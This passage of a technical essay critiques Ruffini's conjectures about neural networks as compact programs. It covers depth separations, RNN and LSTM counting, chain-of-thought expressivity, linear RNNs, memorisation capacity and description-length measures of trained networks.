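$T$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. In $T(T(x))$, the inner $T$ covers the whole range from 0 to 1 on each half of the interval, so the result rises and falls once on each half. Each further application doubles the number of straight pieces, so $T$ applied $k$ times has $2^k$ of them.

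A recurrent network can apply the same two units $k$ times, whereas a deep feedforward network needs a new pair for each application. A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of ReLU units. Each unit has one bend, so $m$ units give at most $m + 1$ linear pieces.

| Network | Units for k = 10 | Units for k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, run for k steps | 2 | 2 |
| Deep, with k hidden layers | 20 | 40 |
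| One hidden layer | at least 1,023 | at least 1,048,575 |

Adding two functions adds their numbers of pieces, whereas feeding one into the other multiplies them. Telgarsky (2015) used this in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* to prove a theorem about classification. He takes $2^k$ evenly spaced points with alternating labels, which a narrow deep network or a small recurrent one can label perfectly. For $k = 43$, the deep network has 172 units, but any two-layer network with up to 524,288 units per layer mislabels at least a sixth of the points.

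Telgarsky (2016), *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, then proved a more general theorem. For every $k$, some network with about $2k^3$ layers and $3k^3$ units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which the deeper network needs only on the order of $k^2$ layers. Eldan and Shamir proved that some functions of many variables need exponentially many units with one hidden layer but not with two, as *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) recounts.

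These theorems establish a large gap for particular functions, and the gap can depend on the form of the input. In Telgarsky's classification problem, a point's label is the last binary digit of its position in the row. If the network received the digits as separate inputs, a single unit could output the label.

The gap also depends on how one measures length. With one hidden layer, the 1,024 units that suffice for $k = 10$ follow a pattern simple enough for a few lines of code to write them all out: the bends are at multiples of 1/1,024, and the weights after the first alternate between −2,048 and 2,048. For any simple function on a finite set of inputs, a short program can tabulate the function and print the table as a shallow network. Therefore, if implementation length means the length of the shortest description, the most compact networks of all three types differ in length by at most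 a constant. Ruffini's conjecture is nontrivial only if each weight counts separately, which is probably what he intended, since he links implementation length to the number of parameters.

### When a shallow network needs a table

Ruffini goes too far when he describes shallow networks as essentially limited to lookup tables. The *parity* of $n$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A table for it has $2^n$ rows, but a network with one hidden layer needs only $n$ threshold units, where the $i$-th unit outputs 1 if at least $i$ of the inputs are 1:

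$$h_i = \mathbf{1}[x_1 + \dots + x_n \ge i], \qquad \text{out} = h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - h_4 + \dots$$

If three inputs are 1, the first three units turn on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For 64 bits, the network has 64 hidden units, while the table has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows.

This works because a threshold unit adds up its inputs. A single AND, OR or NOT gate can't do that, and Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that shallow circuits of these gates need exponential size even to approximate parity. What a shallow network can compute therefore depends on what each unit can do.

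Whether a network has to act as a table depends on the function it computes. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions from $n$ bits to one bit, but a network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{Wb}$ settings. Most functions therefore need about $2^n$ bits of weights in any architecture, whether shallow, deep or recurrent. Telgarsky similarly proves that for nearly all random labelings of enough points, every setting of a given network's weights mislabels at least a quarter of the points.

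Simple functions also contradict Ruffini's expectation that the gap widens steadily with the ratio of compressed data size to program length. For example, one threshold unit can recognise the class of all $n$-bit strings that end in 1, even though the ratio is huge because the program is tiny and a randomly ordered stack of the strings is enormous even when compressed. Recurrence and depth help when a function has a short program that needs many steps in sequence, and size alone doesn't show whether a program needs them.

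### What Turing completeness assumes

Ruffini bases the top of his hierarchy on a theorem that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s. They showed that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) explains the construction, which stores a stack of bits in one hidden unit as a base-4 fraction. To push a 0, the network replaces the unit's value $g$ with $g/4 + 1/4$, and to push a 1, it uses $g/4 + 3/4$. Starting from an empty stack, $g = 0$, pushing a 0 and then a 1 gives 13/16. The top bit is 1 because this value is at least 3/4. Computing $4g - 3$ removes that bit and leaves 1/4. Two such stacks can act as the tape, one for each side of the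 machine's current position. To move along the tape, the network pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other.

The proof needs numbers of unlimited precision, because every push adds two binary digits. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) estimates that a 32-bit number has room for only about 15 pushes. The tent map has the same problem, since each application removes one binary digit of $x$. An input with 24 binary digits reaches 0 after at most 25 steps and stays there.

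The proof also allows the network to read the whole input and then run for any number of steps before producing an output. In ordinary use, a recurrent network takes one step per symbol and stops when the input ends, so the input's length sets the number of steps, unlike the open-ended loop in Ruffini's comparison. Weiss and colleagues add that training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights.

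With fixed precision and one step per symbol, a simple recurrent network is a finite automaton. If it has $d$ hidden units of $b$ bits each, it has at most $2^{db}$ possible hidden states, and the next one depends only on the current one and the next symbol. The converse also holds: *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that a simple ReLU network can imitate any finite automaton, with one hidden unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. Such a network can work as follows. The unit for state $q$ and symbol $s$ computes

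$$h_{q,s} = \text{relu}\big([\text{the automaton is in } q] + [\text{the next symbol is } s] - 1\big)$$

which is 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. The previous hidden state determines the first bracket, because each pair of state and symbol leads to one known next state.

For parity, two states and two symbols give four units, which handle strings of any length, whereas the shallow network above needs $n$ units and works only for strings of length $n$. A fixed loop is therefore useful even without Turing completeness. Adding an external memory doesn't necessarily take a network beyond finite automata. The *neural Turing machine*, a network with a memory it can read and write, is still only a finite automaton at finite precision, as *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out, because the memory doesn't grow with the input.

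### How an LSTM counts

A standard test of whether a network can do more than a finite automaton uses strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, such as aaabbb. An automaton with a fixed number of states can't recognise these strings for every $n$, because it would need a different state for each number of a's.

An LSTM can use its cell state as a counter. Large positive biases hold the forget gate $f$ and input gate $i$ near 1, and large weights of opposite sign make the candidate value $\tilde c$ close to +1 for an a and −1 for a b. The update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde c_t$ then adds or subtracts 1. With ideal gates, aaabbb gives:

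| Symbol | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell after the symbol | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | in the a's |
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | in the a's |
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 3 | in the a's |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | in the b's |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | in the b's |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | in the b's |

But a final count of 0 isn't enough, because the string aabbab takes the counter through 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 and also ends at 0. The network has to track which part of the string it is in and reject any string in which an a follows a b. The machine that Weiss and colleagues define does this with three states: "in the a's", "in the b's" and "rejected". It accepts only if it ends in the b's with the counter at 0. An LSTM can track the order with two more cells, one recording that a b has appeared and the other that an a has followed it.

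The output $h = \tanh(c)$ makes zero easy to detect, since $\tanh(0) = 0$ and $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76. Comparing two large counters is much harder, because $\tanh(50)$ and $\tanh(51)$ are both practically 1.

A simple recurrent network with a squashing function can't count this way because its hidden values stay within fixed limits. The *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, can't either, because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, which keeps the state from growing. Recurrent networks with ReLU activations have no upper limit on their hidden values and can count, though Weiss and colleagues note that they are notoriously hard to train.

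This is compatible with the theorem that ReLU networks at finite precision are finite automata, because "finite precision" means different things in the two results. The theorem assumes a fixed number of bits, so every counter eventually stops. A 32-bit floating-point counter, for example, can't go beyond 16,777,216 in steps of 1. Weiss and colleagues let the count grow without limit and ask whether the mechanism has to tell apart values that are ever closer together. The counter needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to reach $n$, while the Siegelmann–Sontag stack needs two bits for every symbol it stores.

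Actual gates never reach 1, because the sigmoid only approaches it. Suppose each $a$ adds 0.99 to the cell and each $b$ subtracts 0.98. After $n$ of each, the cell holds $0.01n$. At $n = 100$ it holds 1, as if there were one extra $a$, so the network may reject the correct string and accept one with an extra $b$.

A forget gate below 1 causes a different error, because the cell loses a fraction of its value at every step. With a forget gate of 0.999 and otherwise perfect steps, the cell ends at about −0.4 for $n = 20$ and −9 for $n = 100$. The error grows roughly with the square of $n$ at first. Unless another error offsets this one, keeping it within half a step at $n = 256$ requires a gate within about 1/130,000 of 1, and so a total input to the sigmoid close to 12.

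Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM with ten cells on strings with $n$ up to 100. It classified strings correctly up to $n = 256$, then began rejecting valid strings and accepting those with one extra b, as expected from this kind of drift. Plots of its cell state showed cells counting up and down. A GRU with the same number of units accepted strings with an extra b for $n$ above 38, well inside its training range. The LSTM classified 100% of random test strings correctly, and the GRU 87%. So training gave the LSTM an approximate version of the counting program.

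An LSTM with a few counters is still not a general computer. For example, it can't recognise palindromes of every length with a marker in the middle, such as abbxbba. There are 1,048,576 possible first halves of 20 letters when each letter is a or b. A machine with four states and two counters that change by at most 1 per letter can be in at most 4 × 41² = 6,724 configurations after 20 letters, so it can't distinguish all of them. Solving this task at every length takes a stack or something equally powerful. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* proves that a recurrent network with a suitable stack can recognise all *context-free languages*, a class that includes these palindromes.

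### How written steps give a transformer a loop

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute under this limit. If the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer that answers immediately can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Parity is in TC⁰ because majority gates can be used to count the 1s in the input.

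In a shell game with five objects, the input is a list of swaps and the task is to give the final arrangement. There are 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, so the automaton construction gives a recurrent network with 1,200 units that works for any number of swaps. No transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length if the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

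Adding depth rapidly increases the number of swaps a network can track. We can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a transformer can do this by repeating a block of layers a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the input length. They calculate that 32 layers are enough to imitate a finite automaton on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for 440,000. The limit for fixed depth can therefore be irrelevant in practice. In their training experiments, the depth transformers needed grew roughly as the theory predicts.

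Another solution is to let the transformer write out intermediate steps, known as *chain of thought*. In the shell game, it can write the arrangement after each swap. Each new arrangement then depends only on the previous one and a single swap, which a fixed number of layers can handle. The network runs again for every word or symbol (*token*) it writes, which gives it a loop, and it can read everything it has written so far, which gives it a memory.

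The same idea lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token recording the new state, the symbol written on the tape and the direction of movement. It never stores the tape itself. Instead, it adds up all the past movements to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written then.

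The number of written steps determines what the transformer can compute. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within TC⁰. If it can grow polynomially, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, it is Turing complete. The large weights and fine precision of older constructions are unnecessary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a transformer with weights of only −1, 0 and 1 can simulate a machine running for $t$ steps, although the number of layers grows with $\log t$.

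*Looped transformers* can take the extra steps internally, by running the same block of layers several times before writing a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that writes one token after $L$ passes through the block, instead of writing $L$ tokens. But a block trained with a certain number of passes may not work for more. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) stresses that theorems about what looped transformers can represent don't settle whether it will, and notes that earlier recurrent models sometimes got worse when run for too long.

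### Newer recurrent networks

*Linear recurrent networks* avoid the slow step-by-step training of older recurrent networks with an update of the form

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the input at step $t$ but not on the stored state. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine them in pairs, just as with the swaps.

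The choice of $A_t$ matters a great deal. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate this with DeltaNet, a linear design whose update matrix, in the simplest case, is $I - \beta kk^\top$. For $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two settings $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ give

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

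The matrix for $\beta = 1$ replaces two stored values with their average and loses the difference between them, while the matrix for $\beta = 2$ swaps them. Early DeltaNets kept $\beta$ below 1. Raising the limit to 2 lets the network track swaps, which it must do to play the shell game.

Linear networks still can't do everything that older, nonlinear ones can. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a path-following task in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* The input lists one-way connections between numbered points, sorted by starting point, with at most one leaving each point. A program can find out whether a path leads from one point to another by storing its current point and moving whenever the next connection starts there. A nonlinear recurrent network can do this with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Its update can compare the stored point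 with the input, but $A_t$ in a linear network can't depend on what the network has stored. The proof that linear networks fail at this task relies on another unproved conjecture about circuits.

All recurrent networks with a small state have trouble recalling arbitrary details from a long input, while transformers do this well. Suppose a program defines a long list of bits and five variables that hold positions in the list, swaps the variables many times, and then returns the bit at position *a*. A transformer can look up the bit but loses track of the swaps, while a recurrent network can track the swaps but can't store the list. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid network, which has both recurrent and transformer layers, can solve this task. Their small trained hybrid did so reliably at lengths where purely recurrent networks and pure transformers failed.

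They also trained a hybrid language model with 7 billion parameters, which matched a similar transformer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using 49% fewer training tokens. This shows that the hybrid learns efficiently, but not that running programs of this kind is the reason, since most of the test doesn't involve tracking variables.

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues trained several architectures, including transformers, on path-following with up to 100 points. All of them reached high accuracy on new examples of the same size. No theorem rules this out for transformers, because the task's length was limited. On examples with up to 300 points, only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed near perfect. On repeated multiplication of 3-by-3 matrices, which is theoretically possible for DeltaNet but not for transformers, DeltaNet still worked on sequences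 longer than those it was trained on, while the transformer did not.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found a similar difference when networks were trained to track variables in records of Python sessions. DeltaNet with the wider range of $\beta$ learned to track the variables even though the records rarely revealed their values, and it generalised reliably. Transformers failed even when the records often revealed the values. When changes to the variables were partly random or hidden, a linear update was no longer enough for exact tracking, because the network would have to rescale its stored probabilities at each step to sum to 1, which is a nonlinear operation.

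## Is a trained network a compact description of its data?

Whether an architecture can express a program briefly is one question, and whether training finds a brief version is another. Ruffini's implementation efficiency, $E = K[f]/l(N)$, compares the complexity of the function $f$ that a network computes with the network's *implementation length* $l(N)$, the length of the shortest program that specifies its architecture and weights. He assumes that $E$ lies between 0 and 1 after some normalisation, but we can derive the upper limit. Take the bits that specify the network and add a loop that runs it on every possible input and prints the ones it accepts. The result is a program that lists the class, so

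$$K[f] \le l(N) + c, \qquad E \le 1 + \frac{c}{l(N)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the loop and of the interpreter for the network. For large networks the ceiling is practically 1.

### A table with 12,769 entries

Addition modulo 113 adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A table of all the answers has 113² = 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits. The formula takes perhaps a hundred bits. A small network for the task might have 200,000 weights of 32 bits each, or 6.4 million bits, which is about 73 times as long as the table and 64,000 times as long as the formula.

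But $l(N)$ refers to the shortest description, and the training process gives a much shorter one than the list of weights. A script of perhaps 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, could generate the table, draw pseudorandom starting weights from a fixed seed and train the network. Running it again reproduces all 6.4 million bits if the computer does the arithmetic the same way.

This works just as well for a network that has merely stored the table, since stopping the training earlier, for example, changes only a number in the script. The description is short because the table is simple, and it doesn't show how the network gets its answers. Efficiency is also impossible to measure in general, because in practice we only have upper bounds on $K[f]$ and $l(N)$, and the ratio of two upper bounds doesn't bound the ratio of the true values.

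Length still matters, because a short description can guarantee accuracy on new cases. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give a standard form of the guarantee. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R$ is the error rate on $n$ independent training examples, $R$ is the true error rate, and $L$ is the length of the learned program in a code fixed before seeing the data. Suppose a program gets 4,000 randomly chosen sums right. If it is 100 bits long, its true error rate is below 10%, with 99% confidence. At 6.4 million bits, the formula bounds the error rate by 23.5, which is useless, and it stays useless until the description is shorter than about 11,500 bits. A longer program may still be accurate, but this argument can't show it.

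A learner therefore needs more data if its language requires longer programs. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares Turing machines with networks that never reuse a weight, assuming a learner that always finds the shortest program consistent with its examples. For some functions of $n$ bits, the learner needs more examples with networks than with Turing machines, by a factor that grows almost in proportion to $n$, even if the machines must run in polynomial time. No practical training method finds the shortest program, so the comparison is theoretical.

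### Room to memorise

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Standard image networks still learned to reproduce the label of every training picture. Random labels for ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and almost no set of them has a much shorter description, even for someone who has the pictures, so the weights must have contained nearly all of those bits. The same kinds of network classify new pictures well after training on real labels, so a perfect score on the training data doesn't show that a network has found a rule.

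Later experiments measured how much data a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. GPT-type networks stored up to about 3.6 bits per weight when trained on uniformly random data, where there is nothing to generalise from. Small transformers trained on random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored less, about 0.78 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Capacity therefore depends on the data and the training, but in each case it grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

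Even at 0.78 bits per weight, the 200,000-weight network in the addition example would have room for 157,000 bits, nearly twice the whole table. It could solve the task by storage alone. (The next section looks at what such networks do in fact.)

Large language models, by contrast, have far more training data than they can store. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model has 0.18 bits of storage for each token, but specifying a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes nearly 16 bits. Even if the text could be compressed to a quarter of its size, less than 5% of it would fit. Such a model can contain many passages word for word, but not most of its training text. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorised until they reached capacity, and that memorisation of individual examples then declined as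 the models began to generalise.

### Most weight settings have no short description

A more general objection comes from counting. There are $2^n$ programs of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n/2+1}$ descriptions of at most $n/2$ bits. At most one in $2^{n/2-1}$ programs can therefore have a description at most half its length. For programs of 1,000 bits, that is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, applies this to neural networks. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows are labelled with operations, and a program implements the algorithm if replacing each label with code produces that program. He calls an algorithm *succinct* if it is much shorter than the program. As programs get longer, the share that have a succinct algorithm tends to zero, so he concludes that we shouldn't expect one for a generic setting of a large network's weights. This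 argument requires a fixed procedure for turning the algorithm back into the program. Otherwise, a graph with a single arrow, whose label is replaced by the whole program, would be a succinct algorithm for every program.

Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms. Counting the possible weight settings doesn't settle the question, because trained weights are not typical of those settings. The script for the addition network has 24,000 bits, and scripts of that length can produce at most $2^{24{,}000}$ of the $2^{6{,}400{,}000}$ possible settings. This argument is weaker for a language model, whose training text may take more bits to write down than its weights.

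Ruffini anticipated another reply. He imagines a program that writes and erases a billion random digits before it gives its answer. Its text may be huge and incompressible, but the model it implements is simple. A network with nodes that don't contribute to its output is similar. We therefore learn little from counting programs about the complexity of the functions they compute.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, show how large the difference can be. They gave a network with ten layers random weights 100 million times and recorded which function of seven bits it computed. Such a function is a list of 128 answers, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, of them. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they measured how well a Lempel-Ziv method compresses the list. The probability of a function $f$ roughly obeyed

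$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. A list of random weights is about as incompressible as a list can be, and yet simple functions came up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. Complex functions are more numerous, by a factor of about $2$ for each extra bit of complexity, but each is less probable by about the same factor. The two effects nearly cancelled, so that random weights gave simple and complex functions about equally often.

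This resembles the *Solomonoff prior*, the probability that a randomly chosen program outputs a given string $x$, which is about $2^{-K(x)}$. Ruffini conjectures that most real data come from short programs, as this prior suggests. If so, networks start with a bias that suits the data. The experiment supports the claim that networks have this bias, but not the conjecture about real data.

To find out whether the bias toward simple functions matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the weights from a wider range, which makes networks with a tanh activation behave chaotically. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any 64 answers, and choosing among them at random does no better than guessing. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors on simple targets, but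 both did badly on very complex ones. The weakly biased network still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. The preprint *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that in the fully chaotic limit the bias disappears and all functions are equally probable.

A Lempel-Ziv method detects repetition but not other regularities, so the experiment may count some functions with short programs as complex. The experiment also uses tiny functions, with only seven input bits. Studying networks of practical size requires a way to estimate how much information training has put into the weights.

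### Describing a network by how it learned

Any predictor can serve as a compressor. If it assigns probability $p$ to the next symbol, arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ and 0.15 bits for $p = 0.9$. So a language model that predicts text well also compresses it well. But decompressing the text requires the model too, and a model with 100 million 32-bit weights takes up 3.2 billion bits.

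*Prequential coding*, which goes back to Philip Dawid in 1984, avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it in the same way. They continue like this with every batch. At the end, the receiver has all the data and an exact copy of the trained network. The total cost is

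$$L = \sum_{t} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_t(X_t)}$$

where $P_t$ is the network before it trains on batch $X_t$. This is the area under the curve of the training loss.

Suppose the code length per symbol falls steadily from 5 bits to 2 over the first million symbols and then stays at 2 for nine million more. The full code takes 3.5 + 18 = 21.5 million bits. Encoding the same ten million symbols with the finished network would take 20 million bits. The difference of 1.5 million bits is a common estimate of the information in the network. It is only an estimate, because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound, and nobody can rebuild the network from those 1.5 million bits alone.

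Qiu and colleagues found a code that does allow this, at least for a copy of the network. A *teacher* network trains on real data. A *student* network generates candidate batches from its own predictions, using pseudorandom numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The sender picks one of the candidates by a rule that makes the result look like a random sample from the teacher, and sends only its number in the list. The student then trains on that batch. The expected cost of each step is close to

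$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_t}\left[\log_2 \frac{Q_t(x)}{P_t(x)}\right]$$

where $Q_t$ is the teacher and $P_t$ the student. If they agree, the first candidate will do and the message takes only a few bits, however unpredictable the data are.

For transformers with 100 million weights trained on text and images, the description took between ten and a hundred times fewer bits per token than with prequential coding. Language models trained on 20 tokens per weight needed about 1 bit per weight, and larger models needed less. At that rate, a model with a billion weights can be described in a billion bits, or a twentieth of a bit per training token. This is very short compared with the data, but far too long for anyone to read as a program.

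Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even when they had a hundred times as many weights. Ranking networks by their number of weights can therefore put them in the wrong order. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also shortened the code, even though it increased the total number of weights.

However, the code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher, and decoding it requires repeating the student's training. The code also includes anything the student learned early and later forgot, so it may still be longer than necessary. Sending a batch on which the networks disagree by $k$ bits requires searching about $2^k$ candidates, so Qiu and colleagues mostly calculate the code's length without producing the code.

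Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, asked how precisely one has to specify a trained network's weights. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Keeping the loss within about 0.0001 of its minimum requires both weights to within about 0.01, which takes roughly 13 bits when each can lie anywhere in a range of length 1. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight can have any value and about 7 bits are enough. *Singular learning theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with such redundant weights, describes this with the *learning coefficient* $\lambda$. The share of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so specifying one of them takes about $\lambda \log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits. With $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$ if every weight matters independently, as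 in the first case, and smaller if some are redundant.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels needed increased linearly with the estimated learning coefficient $\lambda$ ($R^2 = 0.98$). Later checkpoints needed finer levels, as one would expect if training had put more information into the weights. But the estimates of $\lambda$ are sensitive to the estimator's settings, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers.

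### The shortest program may be too slow

Ruffini's optimal model is the shortest program whatever its running time, but a network has a limited number of steps. Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only programs that run within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest two-part description of the data $X$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \text{ within } T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

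They call the length of the program, $|P^*|$, the *epiplexity* of the data. The second term measures what remains unpredictable within the time limit. Searching all programs is impossible, so they estimate both terms by training networks and measuring those networks with the two coding methods above.

Cellular automata show how this differs from Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a rule. For rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks soon made nearly perfect predictions and absorbed little information. For rule 30, which produces apparently random rows, they made no progress and also absorbed little. For rule 54, they kept improving and absorbed a lot. Yet all three rules have programs of almost the same length, each consisting of a table of eight entries and a loop.

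A network's best description of data from the cellular automaton Rule 54 can also be longer than the program that produced the data. As Finzi and colleagues increased the computing power, networks that predicted the final row directly absorbed more structure, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Beyond a certain point, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the estimated description suddenly became much shorter, likely because these networks had learned to run the rule itself. A network that is much longer than the generating program may therefore still be close to the best model for the number of steps it can run.

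The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final position. The two versions have the same Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. With enough computing power, the networks absorbed more structure when the position came first, because they had to infer how it could have arisen. Those networks were also better at later learning to judge which player was ahead.

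Structure makes up only a small part of the information in natural data. By one group's estimates, more than 99% of the information in a set of small pictures was unpredictable detail, and text contained more structure than the pictures for the same number of tokens. So even an excellent network is a compact description of only the regular part of such data, and the rest has to be stored separately.

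### When training misses the exact program

A short program can exactly describe the strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, and an LSTM can run it by counting. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) asked why training doesn't find this program. They built by hand an LSTM with three hidden units that gives the right probabilities for every $n$. They then trained networks of the same shape to predict the next symbol, in 3,360 runs with different amounts of data, starting weights, penalties and stopping rules.

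They tested the networks on every $n$ up to 1,500, scoring the positions where the next symbol is certain. The best trained network scored 77.3%, compared with 100% for the hand-built one. Its training strings went up to $n = 21$, and it was right up to $n = 72$, but from $n = 73$ its counter had drifted enough for it to accept strings with one b missing.

More training wouldn't necessarily help, because the exact, hand-built network doesn't have the lowest training error. A network trained without early stopping had a lower error, 0.357 against 0.358, but scored only 65% on the test. It had presumably fitted chance features of the sample, such as how often each length occurred.

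The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, by their size (L1) or their square (L2). This makes the problem worse here, because the hand-built network uses weights such as 127 to hold its gates open. But a large number can have a short description. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its numerator and denominator, which takes 19 bits for 127 and 41 for 0.391. The L2 penalty is about 16,000 for 127 and 0.15 for 0.391. They also tried an objective that adds the length of the encoded weights to the length of the data when encoded using the network's predictions. The table shows the lowest value of each objective they found near each network (lower is better).

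| Objective | Hand-built LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty (factor 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty (factor 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Among the networks Lan and colleagues examined near the exact one, description length was lowest for the exact network, while the L1 and L2 objectives were lowest for networks that made mistakes. They could examine only a small fraction of the possible weights, so some other network might score even lower on any of these objectives.

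Gradient descent can't minimise description length directly, because the code length jumps as a weight changes. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search that changed the connections and units of small recurrent networks as well as the weights. The resulting networks learned to add numbers and learned several kinds of strings, including $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$, $a^nb^{2n}$ and $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$, often with 100% accuracy. The networks were small enough to read, so Lan and colleagues could prove that they were correct for inputs of any length.

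These results support the link between short descriptions and exact rules, but they are also evidence that ordinary training does not produce short descriptions by default. The trained LSTM contains a recognisable counter, but its weights are specified to more digits than the rule requires. It is unclear how far these results apply to larger tasks, where nobody can build the exact network by hand and evolutionary search is much harder.

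### Disturbing an input or a node

Ruffini argues that one can recognise an efficient network by disturbing it. If such a network detects a small class, such as hands, then disturbing a picture of a hand will almost always change the output from 1 to 0. Disturbing a node will almost always do the same if the network is deep. He suggests a link to a measure of consciousness based on the brain's response to magnetic pulses.

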